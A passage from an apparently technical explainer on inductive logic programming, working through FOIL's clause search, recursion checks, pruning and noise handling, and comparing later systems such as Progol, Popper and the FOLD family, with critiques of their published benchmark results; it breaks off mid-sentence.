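In Quinlan's trace, the next literal is linked(X, Z), which means that X has a link to some node Z. Z is a new variable, and later literals may depend on its value, so FOIL replaces each pair with one triple for every value Z can take. Node 0 links to 1 and to 3, so the positive pair (0,2) becomes two positive triples, (0,2,1) and (0,2,3). The negative pair (0,7) becomes (0,7,1) and (0,7,3). Nodes 2, 5 and 8 have no outgoing links, so the 27 negative pairs that start from them disappear. The other 35 negative pairs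 become 54 triples.

| Second clause so far | Positives | Negatives | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| no literals | 9 pairs | 62 pairs | 2.98 |
| linked(X, Z) | 18 triples | 54 triples | 2.00 |
| linked(X, Z), can-reach(Z, Y) | 10 triples | 0 | 0 |

These pairs and triples are called *tuples*, ordered lists with one value for each variable in the clause. "Positives kept" counts tuples from before the literal was added, so it is 9 for linked(X, Z), while I after is calculated from the new triples. The gain is 9 × (2.98 − 2.00) = 8.8. If FOIL counted the 18 positive triples as positives kept, a literal could raise its score just by offering many values for its new variable. The purity is still somewhat distorted, because a node with two links counts twice and a node with one link counts once. Of the triples, 18 out of 72 (25%) are positive, compared with 9 out of 44 (about 20%) of the surviving pairs.

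Two literals could now finish the clause. linked(Z, Y) requires a direct link from Z to Y, and can-reach(Z, Y) requires a chain of any length. Neither leaves any negatives, so each positive triple is worth the full 2 bits, and only the number kept separates them:

- can-reach(Z, Y) keeps 10 triples and gains 10 × 2 = 20.0.
- linked(Z, Y) keeps 6 triples and gains 6 × 2 = 12.0.

Purity alone would call this a tie. Because of the weight, FOIL chooses the literal that covers more and completes the clause

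can-reach(X, Y) ← linked(X, Z), can-reach(Z, Y)

In words, X can reach Y if X links to some node that can reach Y. A clause that uses the predicate it defines is *recursive*. Some triples fail, such as (0,4,1), where node 1 cannot reach node 4. But a pair needs only one surviving triple, and (0,4) still has (0,4,3). All nine pairs have one, so the rule is complete. It works for networks of any size, as long as they have no loops.

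With linked(Z, Y), the clause would have covered only chains of exactly two links. It would have missed (0,5), (0,6), (3,8) and (0,8), which need three or four links, and FOIL would have had to write another clause for each length. Those clauses would fit this network but fail on one with a chain of five links.

While learning, FOIL checks whether can-reach(Z, Y) holds by looking the pair up in the list of positive examples, because the rule it would otherwise run does not exist yet. Mooney concludes that learning recursive rules requires a complete list of positives for the objects involved. If (4,8) had been left off the list, the triple (3,8,4) would have failed, and the recursive clause would have missed (3,8) even though the clause itself is correct.

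### Which literals FOIL may try

In the 1990 version a literal takes one of four forms.

| Form | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|
| a predicate applied to variables | linked(X, Z) | X links to Z |
| the negation of one | ¬long(B) | B is not long |
| two variables are equal | C = E | C and E are the same |
| two variables differ | C ≠ E | C and E are not the same |

A condition in a FOIL rule can test whether two variables are equal. In Quinlan's chess task, FOIL had to learn which positions of two kings and a white rook are illegal, and one of its clauses has the single condition C = E, meaning that the rook and the black king are in the same row. A later version of FOIL adds comparisons with constants and numerical thresholds.

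Some simple ideas do not fit into these forms. Quinlan's example is the rule that a robot moves one block and all the other blocks stay where they are. A new variable in a FOIL clause always means "there is some", as in "X links to some Z", and a negation applies to a single predicate, but "all the other blocks" requires a variable that ranges over every block. For photographs, FOIL could express that some person overlaps a chair but would have difficulty expressing that every person does.

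Every literal must also reuse at least one variable already in the clause. If FOIL is learning a rule for eastbound trains and the clause contains only the variable A, for the train, then adding long(B) with B new would mean only that a long car exists somewhere in the data. That is equally true for every train, so the literal multiplies all the tuples by the same number, which leaves the purity unchanged and gives zero gain. If has-car(A, B) is added first, long(B) refers to a car of train A.

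The order of literals matters even more when one is negated. "has-car(A, B), ¬long(B)" is true of a train with some car that is not long. If the literals are reversed, Prolog, the programming language whose notation FOIL uses, evaluates ¬long(B) before B has a value. The literal then means that nothing at all is long, so a single long car anywhere makes it false. A negated literal may still contain a new variable as long as it also contains an old one. For example, RAPID's ¬people(X, B) means that no B is a person in photograph X.

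Gain can undervalue literals that introduce new variables. For example, has-car(A, B) excludes no trains, but the eastbound clause needs it. In 1990 Quinlan gave unnegated literals with new variables a very small credit, so that FOIL would add one when no other literal seemed to help and then search again with the extra variables.

The later version relies on *determinate* literals, an idea from another ILP system, Golem. A determinate literal introduces new variables that have exactly one possible value for each positive tuple and at most one for each negative, so adding it loses no positives and does not increase the number of tuples. The literal linked(X, Z) is not determinate, because node 0 has two links. In *Learning First-Order Definitions of Functions*, Quinlan illustrates determinate literals with addition, using only the numbers 0, 1 and 2. FOIL has to learn plus(A, B, C), meaning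 A + B = C, from the predicate dec(A, D), meaning that D is A − 1.

Six of the 27 possible triples are true sums. For the first clause, FOIL adds the literal A = 0, which keeps nine triples, three of them positive, for a gain of 3 × (2.17 − 1.58) = 1.75. Adding B = C removes the six negatives, which gives the rule "0 + B = B". The three remaining sums are 1 + 0 = 1, 2 + 0 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 2. No single literal comes close to separating them from the negatives, so FOIL adds the two determinate literals, dec(A, D) and dec(C, E), which define D = A − 1 and E = C − 1. It then completes the second clause with plus(B, D, E), which means B + (A − 1) = C − 1 and is true of all three sums and no negatives.

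At each step this version first looks for a literal whose gain is close to the maximum possible. If there is none, it adds every determinate literal. If there are no determinate literals, it takes the literal with the highest positive gain. If no literal has positive gain, it takes the first one that introduces a new variable.

### Avoiding endless recursion

Recursion brings its own danger. Consider the clause

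can-reach(X, Y) ← can-reach(X, Y)

This clause is useless because a program running it would repeat the same query forever. But it gets the highest possible score from the gain formula, so without a check FOIL would always choose it. Its literal is true of all 19 positives and none of the 62 negatives, which gives a gain of 19 × 2.09 = 39.7, almost twice that of linked(X, Y).

An early version of FOIL barred a clause from calling itself with the same values, but Quinlan found that this did not always prevent infinite recursion. If a clause defines R as true of one truth value when R is true of the opposite one, then R(true) calls R(false), which calls R(true) again.

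The 1990 version looks for an *ordering* in which each recursive call moves forward. FOIL checks each predicate once, at the start of the run. Following links through the network never leads back to an earlier node, so FOIL can treat linked(A, B) as "A comes before B". After the literal linked(X, Z), X therefore comes before Z. FOIL then allows the recursive call can-reach(Z, Y), because it replaces X with a later node, Z. The nodes eventually run out, so the calls must end. FOIL rejects can-reach(Y, X) because nothing in the clause puts X and Y in order.

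The check depends on the examples. Adding a link from 8 back to 0 would create a cycle, so linked would no longer supply an ordering and FOIL would have to reject the clause it learned before. It would be right to reject it, because a program running that clause might loop forever. Mooney notes that the check can also reject recursive clauses that would have ended for some more complicated reason. No check could decide every case, because the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will stop, has no general solution.

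The 1990 check examines one clause at a time. The later version, which Quinlan and Cameron-Jones describe, checks all the clauses for a predicate together. It first orders the objects themselves, if the user has not done so. For example, a list comes after its tail, which is the list without its first element. It then uses that order to find which variables in the clause always come before others. Finally, it searches for one way of comparing calls, argument by argument as in a dictionary, that makes every recursive call in the rule smaller than the call that made it. If none exists, FOIL rejects the literal. This method is needed for definitions like Ackermann's function, in which different calls shrink different arguments. Even this version does not guarantee termination when two predicates call each other.

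### Skipping literals that cannot win

Each new variable adds to the number of literals FOIL has to score. Mooney lists the candidates for the first step of a task like can-reach, with two predicates that each take two arguments. With X, Y and one new variable, there are 17 candidates, or 34 with their negations. After FOIL adds linked(X, Z), there are three old variables to combine with a new one, and the same count gives 66 with negations. The number grows much faster when predicates have more arguments.

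Quinlan found that the gain formula itself shows which of these FOIL can skip. The best that any literal can do is to remove every negative, which brings I after down to zero. So a literal can never score more than

maximum gain = positives kept × I before

The same limit applies to any literal formed by replacing a new variable with an old one, because the replacement makes the literal stricter, and a stricter literal cannot keep more positives. For example, if W is new and the maximum gain of linked(Y, W) is below the best score so far, FOIL can skip linked(Y, X), linked(Y, Y) and linked(Y, Z).

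This happens in the second clause for can-reach. After linked(X, Z) there are 18 positive triples and I is 2 bits. Suppose FOIL has already found that can-reach(Z, Y) has a gain of 20. It now tries linked(Y, W), which is true when Y has an outgoing link. Among the positive triples Y is 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8, and only 4 and 6 have outgoing links. That leaves six triples and a maximum gain of 6 × 2 = 12. Since 12 is less than 20, FOIL skips the three stricter versions that replace W with X, Y or Z. It tries literals with many new variables first so that it can skip as many others as possible. Quinlan reports that the saving is often dramatic.

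Quinlan and Cameron-Jones add that FOIL can often abandon a literal partway through scoring it, once it clearly cannot come near the best gain so far. This saves work even when no literal adds a new variable, as with the twelve photographs. Once FOIL has scored "no cabinet" at 3.51, it can count the positives for each other literal before looking at any negatives. "Person" keeps three and "microphone" two, so neither can beat 3.51 and FOIL can skip counting their negatives. "Table" keeps four and could reach 4.00, so FOIL has to finish the count.

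### Trimming a finished clause

A literal that looked good early on may turn out to be unnecessary. When a clause is complete, FOIL tries leaving out each literal in turn and removes it permanently if the shorter clause covers no additional negatives. FOIL keeps both literals in "no cabinet and no bed" because dropping "no cabinet" would make the clause cover the three kitchens, and dropping "no bed" would make it cover B1 and B2.

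In an example from Quinlan, FOIL was learning append(A, B, C), which means that joining list B to the end of list A gives list C. The last clause it built began with a literal that restricted A to exactly two elements. The later literals made this restriction unnecessary, and once FOIL had trimmed it, the clause worked for lists of any length.

The 1990 version of FOIL removed unnecessary literals but not redundant clauses. Its rule for append has four clauses, but the ones for an empty list B and for a list A with a single element are redundant because the other two cover both cases. The later version also checks each clause and drops it if the other clauses cover all its positive examples.

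## Fixing dead ends and scaling the search

Near the end of the 1990 paper, Quinlan gives FOIL a small task that it fails. Two of the four items, 1 and 2, belong to the class P. Three predicates, A, B and C, give each item a value, t or f, so B(1, t) means that item 1 has the value t under B. A fourth predicate, Q, is true only of t.

| Item | In P? | Value under A | Value under B | Value under C |
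|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | t | t | f |
| 2 | yes | f | t | f |
| 3 | no | t | f | f |
| 4 | no | f | f | t |

The members are the items with the value t under B, which makes the definition

P(X) ← B(X, Y), Q(Y)

FOIL has to add B(X, Y) before it can test Y with Q. With two positives and two negatives, I is 1 bit. All four items have some value under B, so B(X, Y) excludes none of them and its gain is zero. The same is true of A(X, Y) and C(X, Y), so the three literals tie, and in Quinlan's words "there is no way that FOIL can pick the winner".

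Quinlan adds that once FOIL has started with A(X, Y), no way of completing the clause gives an acceptably accurate rule. But the table does allow one completion. A and C have the same value only for item 2, so adding C(X, Y) gives a clause that covers item 2 and no negatives. FOIL can then build another clause just for item 1. The resulting rule classifies all four items correctly, but it would accept a fifth item whose values are all f, which the real definition excludes.

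### Repairs to the greedy search

FOIL gives a small credit to literals that introduce new variables, so it can add one even when the gain is zero. The credit doesn't help FOIL choose among A, B and C, because each introduces a new variable and gets the same credit.

Determinate literals solve this task. Each item has exactly one value under each predicate, so A(X, Y), B(X, Z) and C(X, W) are all determinate, and the later version of FOIL adds them at once instead of choosing between tied literals. Q(Z) then keeps both positives and no negatives, for a gain of 2 × 1 = 2, the highest possible for any literal. When FOIL trims the finished clause, it drops A(X, Y) and C(X, W) because the clause still covers no negatives without them, which leaves the correct definition.

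The extra variables slow the search. With three two-argument predicates A, B and C, FOIL can write nine literals when X is the only variable and 72 when there are four variables, before counting negations. The method also doesn't help with literals that are not determinate, such as linked(X, Z).

Trimming, which fixed the clause for append, can remove unneeded determinate literals, but it can't add a literal that the search missed.

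Quinlan proposed two further repairs for future versions:

- With *checkpoints*, FOIL marks each step at which several literals score about the same. If the clause fails, it returns to the latest mark and tries the next literal. In the example it would try A, fail, and go on to B. This costs little when ties are rare. But if every step has three near-equal choices, a clause of five literals can have 3⁵ = 243 versions. A checkpoint also comes into play only after a failure, so a clause that fits the examples for a silly reason never triggers one.
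- With *beam search*, FOIL carries the best N unfinished clauses forward instead of one. A beam of three would keep A, B and C, and the next step would find B with Q. A beam of two might drop B by chance. The work grows by a factor of N, whatever the length of the clause.

Greedy search is worth repairing because it is so fast. On the task of recognising illegal chess positions, Quinlan compared FOIL with CIGOL and DUCE, two logic learners of the time, using published results for both:

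| System | 100 training positions | Time | 1,000 training positions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGOL | 77.2% correct | 21.5 hours | no result | no result |
| DUCE | 33.7% | 2 hours | 37.7% | 10 hours |
| FOIL | 92.5% | 1.5 seconds | 99.4% | 20.8 seconds |

FOIL ran on a faster computer, but no difference in hardware of that period accounts for a gap between hours and seconds. However, FOIL needs a lot of data, because gain is a statistical measure, and with only a handful of examples a useful literal is hard to distinguish from one that fits by chance. To learn append, FOIL used 10,261 tuples and took 188 seconds. Shapiro's MIS, which could ask its user questions, needed 34 facts and 11 seconds, and Quinlan thought that FOIL could probably not have learned append from so few.

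### Searches that give guarantees

The alternative is to search thoroughly enough to guarantee that no better answer exists, but the number of possible clauses can be very large. RAPID's 112 bird attributes and their negations give about 1.8 million clauses of three literals and about 100 million of four. FOIL scores fewer than 900 candidates to build a clause of four literals.

Progol, which Stephen Muggleton published in 1995, reduces this number by starting from one positive example. It uses inverse entailment to build the *bottom clause*, the most specific clause that, given the background facts, covers the example. Among the twelve invented photographs, C5 shows a conference room with a microphone and a person. If the user allowed absences as conditions, its bottom clause would be "microphone, person, no table, no cabinet, no bed". Any clause that covers C5 must draw its literals from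 those five, which leaves 32 possible clauses out of 243. Progol searches them from general to specific, using a score that rewards covering positives and penalises covering negatives and adding literals. It stops when no unexplored clause could score higher than the best one found.

Progol therefore finds the best clause for the chosen example, within the limits the user has set. It still learns clauses one at a time, so the whole rule may be longer than necessary. The bottom clause can also be very long when an example has many parts, because every relation between the parts adds a literal.

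Aleph, Ashwin Srinivasan's ILP system, follows the same steps by default but lets the user change the search and the score. It stops after examining a set number of clauses, so it may miss the best clause if it reaches that limit. Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, object that Aleph cannot handle numeric columns by itself. They also call its search bottom-up, which fits how Aleph builds the bottom clause, but the search that usually follows adds literals, as FOIL's does.

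Many current ILP systems search for the whole rule at once. Popper, which Cropper and Morel described in *Learning Programs by Learning from Failures* (2021), generates a complete rule, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to exclude other rules. If a rule covers a negative, Popper excludes every more general rule, since those cover it too, and if a rule misses a positive, it excludes every more specific rule, since those also miss it. Among the twelve photographs, "microphone" misses C1, so Popper does not need to try "microphone and person" as the whole rule. Because it tries short rules before long ones, the first rule that fits all the examples is also the shortest. Popper would solve Quinlan's task immediately, because it does not use gain to choose conditions.

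The drawback is the number of possible rules. For birds, the 1.8 million three-literal clauses can be combined into more than a trillion pairs, and RAPID averages almost ten clauses per species. Learning from failed rules eliminates large parts of this space, but the rest still grows exponentially with the number of literals. Users have to limit the number of variables, literals and clauses, and the guarantee applies only within those limits.

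*Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) tries to remove useless rules before the search begins. It looks for regularities in the background facts alone, such as that no even number is odd. No sensible rule requires a number to be both even and odd, so a program can remove every rule that does without looking at any examples. In the paper's most striking case, ten seconds of this preparation cut the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds. The speedup depends on the background facts having such regularities. It might be large with the bird attributes, because a bird recorded with a yellow crown usually has no other crown colour.

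### Learning the exceptions

The most active line of work based on FOIL keeps the greedy search but changes what happens when it stalls. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) introduced FOLD (First Order Learner of Default). A *default* is a conclusion that holds unless an exception applies, as in "birds fly, except penguins".

Their example has four animals. Tweety and Et are birds and fly. Polly is a penguin and Kitty is a cat, and neither flies. The background facts also include the rule that every penguin is a bird. With two positives and two negatives, I is 1 bit, and these are the literals that keep any flyers:

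| Literal | Flyers kept | Non-flyers kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | Tweety, Et | Polly | 0.83 |
| not cat | Tweety, Et | Polly | 0.83 |
| not penguin | Tweety, Et | Kitty | 0.83 |

Shakerin and colleagues report that FOIL learns "X flies if X is not a cat and not a penguin" but fails to discover "X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin". The first rule would classify a stone as able to fly. But the table shows another tie, so which rule FOIL finds depends on the order in which the program tries its literals. If it takes "bird" first, "not penguin" is the best literal at the next step, and FOIL learns the second rule.

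FOLD doesn't leave this to chance, because it allows no negated literals at first. It has to start with "bird", which leaves Tweety and Et as positives and Polly as a negative. No other unnegated literal has any gain. FOIL would now turn to negations. FOLD swaps the two lists, so that Polly becomes the positive example and Tweety and Et the negatives, and runs itself again to learn what is special about Polly. "Penguin" covers Polly and neither of the others. FOLD gives the exception an invented name, ab0 (for "abnormal"), and attaches it to the clause:

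fly(X) ← bird(X), not ab0(X)
ab0(X) ← penguin(X)

FOLD can repeat the swap inside an exception, so if some super-penguins can fly, it can learn an exception to the exception. It still needs a pattern to learn a general rule. If the examples include a flying jet but no facts about it, FOLD adds a clause that just names the jet.

Exceptions fix clauses when adding literals can't exclude the last negative examples. They don't make the search look ahead, so FOLD can still go wrong by choosing a bad first literal.

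### One pass per column

FOLD-R, an extension of FOLD, could choose numerical thresholds but was very slow because it went through all the examples again for each possible threshold in a column. With M examples and N different values in the column, that is M × N checks. A table of 32,561 people with 20,000 different values in one column would need about 650 million checks to score that column once.

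FOLD-R++ uses *prefix sums*, which are running totals. Its program counts the positives and negatives at each value in a single pass, then adds the counts up from left to right. Wang and Gupta give an example with eight positives, whose values are 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6 and the letter b, and five negatives, with 2, 4, 6, 7 and the letter a:

| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
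| Positives with this value | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Negatives with this value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To score "at most 3", the program reads off four positives and one negative. For "more than 3", it subtracts those from the totals of seven and four, which gives three of each. The letters fail every numerical comparison. Each threshold now takes a small, constant amount of work, so the time to score the column falls from O(MN) to O(M). On a table of 690 credit applications, the time per run dropped from 11.3 seconds to 0.11.

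FOLD-R++ also changes the score. FOIL's gain depends only on the examples a literal covers, while FOLD-R++ also measures how pure the uncovered examples are, as ID3 does when it splits a group in two. FOLD-R++ allows negated literals from the start, so "bird" and "not cat" can tie again.

A setting called the *ratio* controls when FOLD-R++ stops adding literals and starts learning exceptions. At 0.5, the default in the experiments, it switches once a clause covers no more than one negative for every two positives. At 0, it keeps adding literals until the clause covers no negatives or the search finds no useful literal. Wang and Gupta tried both on the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as age, education and marital status. At 0 the program took about ten minutes and produced hundreds of clauses, while at 0.5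 it took about ten seconds and produced 13, five describing low earners and eight describing exceptions.

FOLD-R++ and its successors are FOIL's fastest descendants, but they read a single table with one row per case, so their rules are propositional. They cannot learn relational rules such as FOIL's rule for eastbound trains, the kind of rule Quinlan built FOIL to learn.

### Shorter rules with FOLD-SE

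Many of the clauses that FOLD-R++ learns cover almost nothing. In one run on the Adult data, two clauses covered 3,428 and 1,999 of the test cases, and none of the other seven covered more than two. Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, dealt with this by rejecting any clause that covers fewer than 0.5% of the training examples. They also replaced the information measure with one they call Magic Gini Impurity. On the Adult data, FOLD-SE needs only two clauses. A person earns at most $50,000 if

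- they have no civilian spouse living with them and a capital gain of at most $6,849, or
- they do have one, their capital gain is at most $5,013, and their education level is at most 12.

Anyone who wants to program the new measure should be careful with the printed formula. For a literal that covers tp positives and fp negatives, and leaves out fn positives and tn negatives, the paper defines the impurity as

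tp × fp ÷ (tp + fp)² + tn × fn ÷ (tn + fn)²

The scores in the paper's worked example do not follow from it. They fit

−(√(tp × fp) + √(tn × fn)) ÷ (tp + fp + tn + fn)

For "more than 3", where tp = 3, fp = 0, fn = 4 and tn = 8, this gives the −0.38 that the paper prints, while the first formula gives 0.22. The paper's example selects the literal "not at most 2", but a program that minimised the printed formula would select "more than 3".

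### Results on tables

Wang and Gupta compared FOLD-SE with four other methods. RIPPER is a rule learner that William Cohen published in 1995. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. The last was a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network with layers of units between input and output. They split each table into ten parts and tested each method on every part in turn after training it on the other nine. These are four of the tables, with accuracy in per cent:

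| Data | Rows | RIPPER | FOLD-R++ | FOLD-SE | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 76 | 77 | 74 | 82 | 76 |
| EEG recordings | 14,980 | 55 | 72 | 67 | 64 | 69 |
| Adult census | 32,561 | 71 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 81 |
| Rain in Australia | 145,460 | 63 | 79 | 82 | 84 | 81 |

Over 17 tables, FOLD-SE and XGBoost both averaged 88% and the network 86%. The number of clauses, exceptions included, and the training times were as follows:

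| Data | Clauses: RIPPER | FOLD-R++ | FOLD-SE | Seconds: RIPPER | FOLD-R++ | FOLD-SE | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 5.4 | 15.9 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| EEG recordings | 43.4 | 69.1 | 5.1 | 13 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 46 | 9 |
| Adult census | 41.4 | 16.8 | 2.0 | 63 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 425 | 300 |
| Rain in Australia | 180.1 | 48.2 | 2.5 | 3,118 | 26 | 10 | 385 | 244 |

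The comparison with RIPPER and FOLD-R++ looks solid. All three read the tables directly, and FOLD-SE produces far fewer clauses with similar or better accuracy on most of them. The EEG data are the clearest case where a smaller model is less accurate. FOLD-SE gets 67% there with about five clauses, FOLD-R++ gets 72% with 69, and an ordinary decision tree in the same paper gets 85% with over 1,100 nodes.

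I would trust the XGBoost and network columns less.

An ensemble of trees should not score 21 points below a single tree on the EEG data. The timings are also odd. XGBoost and the network cannot take words as input, so Wang and Gupta used *one-hot encoding*, which turns each value into its own yes-or-no column. On a table of 30,000 credit card customers, both methods failed because this needed about 39 GB of memory, while FOLD-SE used 53 MB. At eight bytes per entry, 39 GB is enough for about 160,000 columns, but the original table has 24. The encoding seems to have made a separate column for every distinct sum of money, which neither method requires.

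An earlier paper from the same group, *FOLD-RM* (Wang, Shakerin and Gupta, 2022), supports this. It reports that XGBoost reached 84% in half a second on a Parkinson's disease table with 754 columns. In the FOLD-SE paper, XGBoost took 270 seconds on that table and reached 76%. FOLD-SE took about ten seconds, which is much faster than XGBoost's time in the FOLD-SE paper but much slower than its time in *FOLD-RM*. On dry beans, where the task is to name the variety from measurements of the bean, XGBoost was faster even in the FOLD-SE paper, taking 6.0 seconds to FOLD-SE's 9.5.

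### A perfect score on Glass

Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification*, report much stronger results. On Glass, a table of 214 glass samples of six types, FOLD-SE scored 100% and XGBoost 72%. FOLD-SE also scored at least 99% on the other six tables with several classes. The earlier papers give no hint of this:

| Data | FOLD-SE, Murthy and colleagues | Earlier figure from the FOLD group | XGBoost, Murthy and colleagues |
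|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 100% | 63% (FOLD-RM) | 72% |
| Dry beans | 99.2% | 90% (FOLD-SE) | 93% |
| Wine | 100% | 95% (FOLD-SE) | 100% |

The FOLD-SE paper has no result for Glass, so the closest figure is for FOLD-RM, its predecessor for multi-class classification. RIPPER also scored 63% on Glass.

Murthy and colleagues trained XGBoost in an online notebook, using 80% of each table for training and 20% for testing. Its 72% on Glass corresponds to 31 of 43 samples. They ran FOLD-SE through a website at its default settings and do not give the split, but the website probably did hold back test cases. FOLD-SE's score of 94.12% on another table, ecoli, fits 64 of 68 cases, which is about a fifth of the 336 rows, and no whole number out of 336 gives that percentage.

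A likelier cause is the ID column that they added to the multi-class tables to suit the website. The UCI files for glass and dry beans list the samples class by class, so the row number identifies the class. A clause such as "the ID is at most 70" would pick out the first type of glass perfectly. This is a guess, because they do not print the rules for these tables. One reason to doubt it is that their rule for Glass has 18 clauses, more than a row number would require for six types. Searching the rules for the word "ID" would settle the question.

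Other researchers have had trouble repeating such tests. *FOLD-R++* has public code, but *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) leaves out FOLD-SE and FOLD-RM, partly because of "accessibility constraints".

The FOLD-SE paper also reports a suspicious 99% accuracy on the Titanic passengers, for a rule whose main clause is that everyone who is not female died. About one man in five survived, so that clause cannot be so accurate. The 418 test passengers probably come from a Kaggle competition that keeps their real fates private and supplies a sample answer file in which every woman lives and every man dies. A rule tested against that file would score close to 100%.

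### Where scale still hurts

Tables with many classes remain difficult. FOLD-RM takes the most common class among the remaining examples, learns one clause for it, removes the examples it covers and repeats. Each clause applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so a reader of the fifteenth clause has to keep fourteen others in mind. FOLD-RM learned about 186 clauses on the dry bean dataset, which has seven classes, and about 219 on handwritten digits. FOLD-SE cut the number for beans to 15 but lost a point of accuracy.

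FOLD-RM does poorly on some datasets. On the Avila data, which has twelve classes, it got 33% right, compared with 100% for XGBoost and 90% for a neural network. On yeast proteins it got 8%, although always guessing the most common class would get 31%. Wang, Shakerin and Gupta also include three datasets on drug use where every method scored at least 82%, but between 85% and 99.6% of the people in them belong to one class. FOLD-RM did no better on these than always guessing that class.

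Adding predicates gives FOIL more candidates to test at every step. For a table, the extra work is modest, since each new column adds one pass over the data. Real runs take far less time than the worst case, where every clause covers only one example, every literal excludes only one, and the time grows with the number of columns times the cube of the number of rows.

With relations, the number of tuples grows much faster, because each new variable multiplies it. Suppose a thousand photographs each contain ten objects. Adding the literal object(X, A) produces 10,000 tuples, adding object(X, B) produces 100,000, and adding a third object produces a million. Each step is a *join*, a database operation that combines two tables by matching their entries. *QuickFOIL* (Zeng, Patel and Page, 2014) runs a FOIL-like learner inside a database system to benefit from decades of work on fast joins. It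 also uses a new score and a new way of discarding candidates, and it handled data with hundreds of millions of tuples. The FOLD systems avoid joins by using only one table.

The delay matters in image labelling because a person is waiting. A round of HEPHA takes about 45 seconds, and the user may need several. FOIL also starts from scratch each time. Quinlan lists this among its weaknesses and suggests keeping the old rule until it misclassifies a new example, then relearning from all the examples.

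The computation needed to train a neural network grows more predictably. Each pass through the data takes computation roughly proportional to the number of examples times the number of weights. By that measure, Hinton's network for the family trees used its weights about 86 million times during training, in the forward direction alone. FOIL learned the same family relationships in 11 seconds on a 1990 workstation. But a network can learn from small batches of examples, graphics processors can do much of the arithmetic at once, and training can continue from the existing weights when new photographs arrive. A network also avoids FOIL's kind of tie, because every weight can change at every step and no early choice is final. However, training isn't guaranteed to find the best weights either.

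## Learning when some labels are wrong

Suppose one of the twelve photographs, K1, shows a kitchen but is mislabelled as a conference room. The detector found the same two objects, a table and a cabinet, in K1 and in K2, another kitchen that is labelled correctly. The two photographs have identical descriptions and opposite labels, so any clause that covers one also covers the other.

Despite the wrong label, FOIL learns the same first clause as before, with its literals in the opposite order. It first adds "no bed", which now has the highest gain, 2.91, and then "no cabinet". The clause covers the six real conference rooms and no negatives. The outer loop then has one positive left, K1. The best literal for it is "table", which leaves only K1 and the negative K2. Every other literal that is true of K1 is also true of K2, so a program that requires each clause to exclude every negative can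 never finish this one.

Mistakes like this are hard to avoid even in small datasets. Wang and colleagues put the accuracy of human labellers on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, at about 95%. If people labelled birds equally well and made errors independently, a set of 39 labelled images would have an 86% chance of containing at least one mistake.

### The encoding-length limit

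FOIL guards against this by comparing the length of a clause with the length of a list of the positive examples it picks out. If the clause is longer, it doesn't capture a useful pattern. Quinlan took the idea from Jorma Rissanen's Minimum Description Length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that makes the data shortest to communicate.

Both lengths are in bits. For a training set of |T| examples and a clause that covers p positives, listing those positives takes

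log₂|T| + log₂ C(|T|, p) bits

where C(|T|, p) is the number of ways to choose p examples from |T|. Writing one literal takes

1 + log₂(number of predicates) + log₂(number of possible arguments) bits

The single bit records whether the literal is negated, and the other two terms record its predicate and variables. A clause of n literals takes the sum of the bits for each literal, minus log₂(n!), because the order of the literals usually doesn't affect the meaning. FOIL cannot add a literal if the longer clause would take more bits than the list.

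For K1, |T| is 12 and p is 1, so the list takes log₂12 + log₂12 = 7.17 bits. There are five predicates (table, cabinet, person, microphone and bed) and only one variable to apply them to, so a literal takes 1 + log₂5 = 3.32 bits.

| Literals in the clause | Bits to write it | Within 7.17 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | yes |
| 2 | 6.64 − 1 = 5.64 | yes |
| 3 | 9.97 − 2.58 = 7.38 | no |

FOIL can therefore add at most two literals. When it can't add any more, it keeps an inexact clause only if the clause is at least 85% accurate. The clause "table" covers one positive and one negative, K1 and K2, so it is 50% accurate. The first clause already covers C1 to C4, which also contain tables, but even counting them would raise the accuracy to only 83%. FOIL rejects the clause, returns "no bed and no cabinet" as the whole rule, and warns the user that the rule is imperfect. A user who follows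 up the warning will find that the one positive the rule misses is the mislabelled kitchen.

The limit can also block good clauses when examples are scarce. In one of Quinlan's Eleusis games, the dealer's rule was to play either a higher card in the suit before the last card's suit or a lower card in the suit after it. FOIL found the first option, but the limit stopped it from adding the second until Quinlan extended the game by two more accepted cards.

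Nor does the limit catch every wrong label. Suppose the labeller had correctly marked K1 but had called B1, a bedroom with a person in it, a conference room. No other photograph has the same description as B1. FOIL can cover it with "person and no cabinet", which no negative satisfies and which takes 5.64 bits, so it accepts the clause and gives no warning. The rule would now accept any photograph that contains a person and a bed but no cabinet, so an occupied bedroom could pass as a conference room. (Quinlan's formula leaves some doubt about whether |T| includes examples that earlier clauses have covered. If it counts only the six that remain, the list takes 5.17 bits and the limit blocks this clause. K1's clause fails either way.)

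Each literal takes more bits to encode when there are more predicates to choose from. With RAPID's 112 bird attributes, one literal takes 7.8 bits. In a training set of 39 images, a clause of one literal could stay within the limit by covering a single image, but a clause of two would have to cover two images and a clause of three would have to cover four. The limit would therefore discourage long clauses built to fit one wrong label, but it would allow "has a red breast" even if the only red-breasted bird in the training set were mislabeled.

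### Approximate rules for chess

The chess task from the previous section gives the best evidence that inexact clauses are worth keeping. The predicates describe only whether two rows or columns are the same, adjacent, or in order, and Quinlan notes that they allow no simple correct definition of an illegal position. From 100 positions, 32 of them illegal, FOIL learned that a position is illegal if

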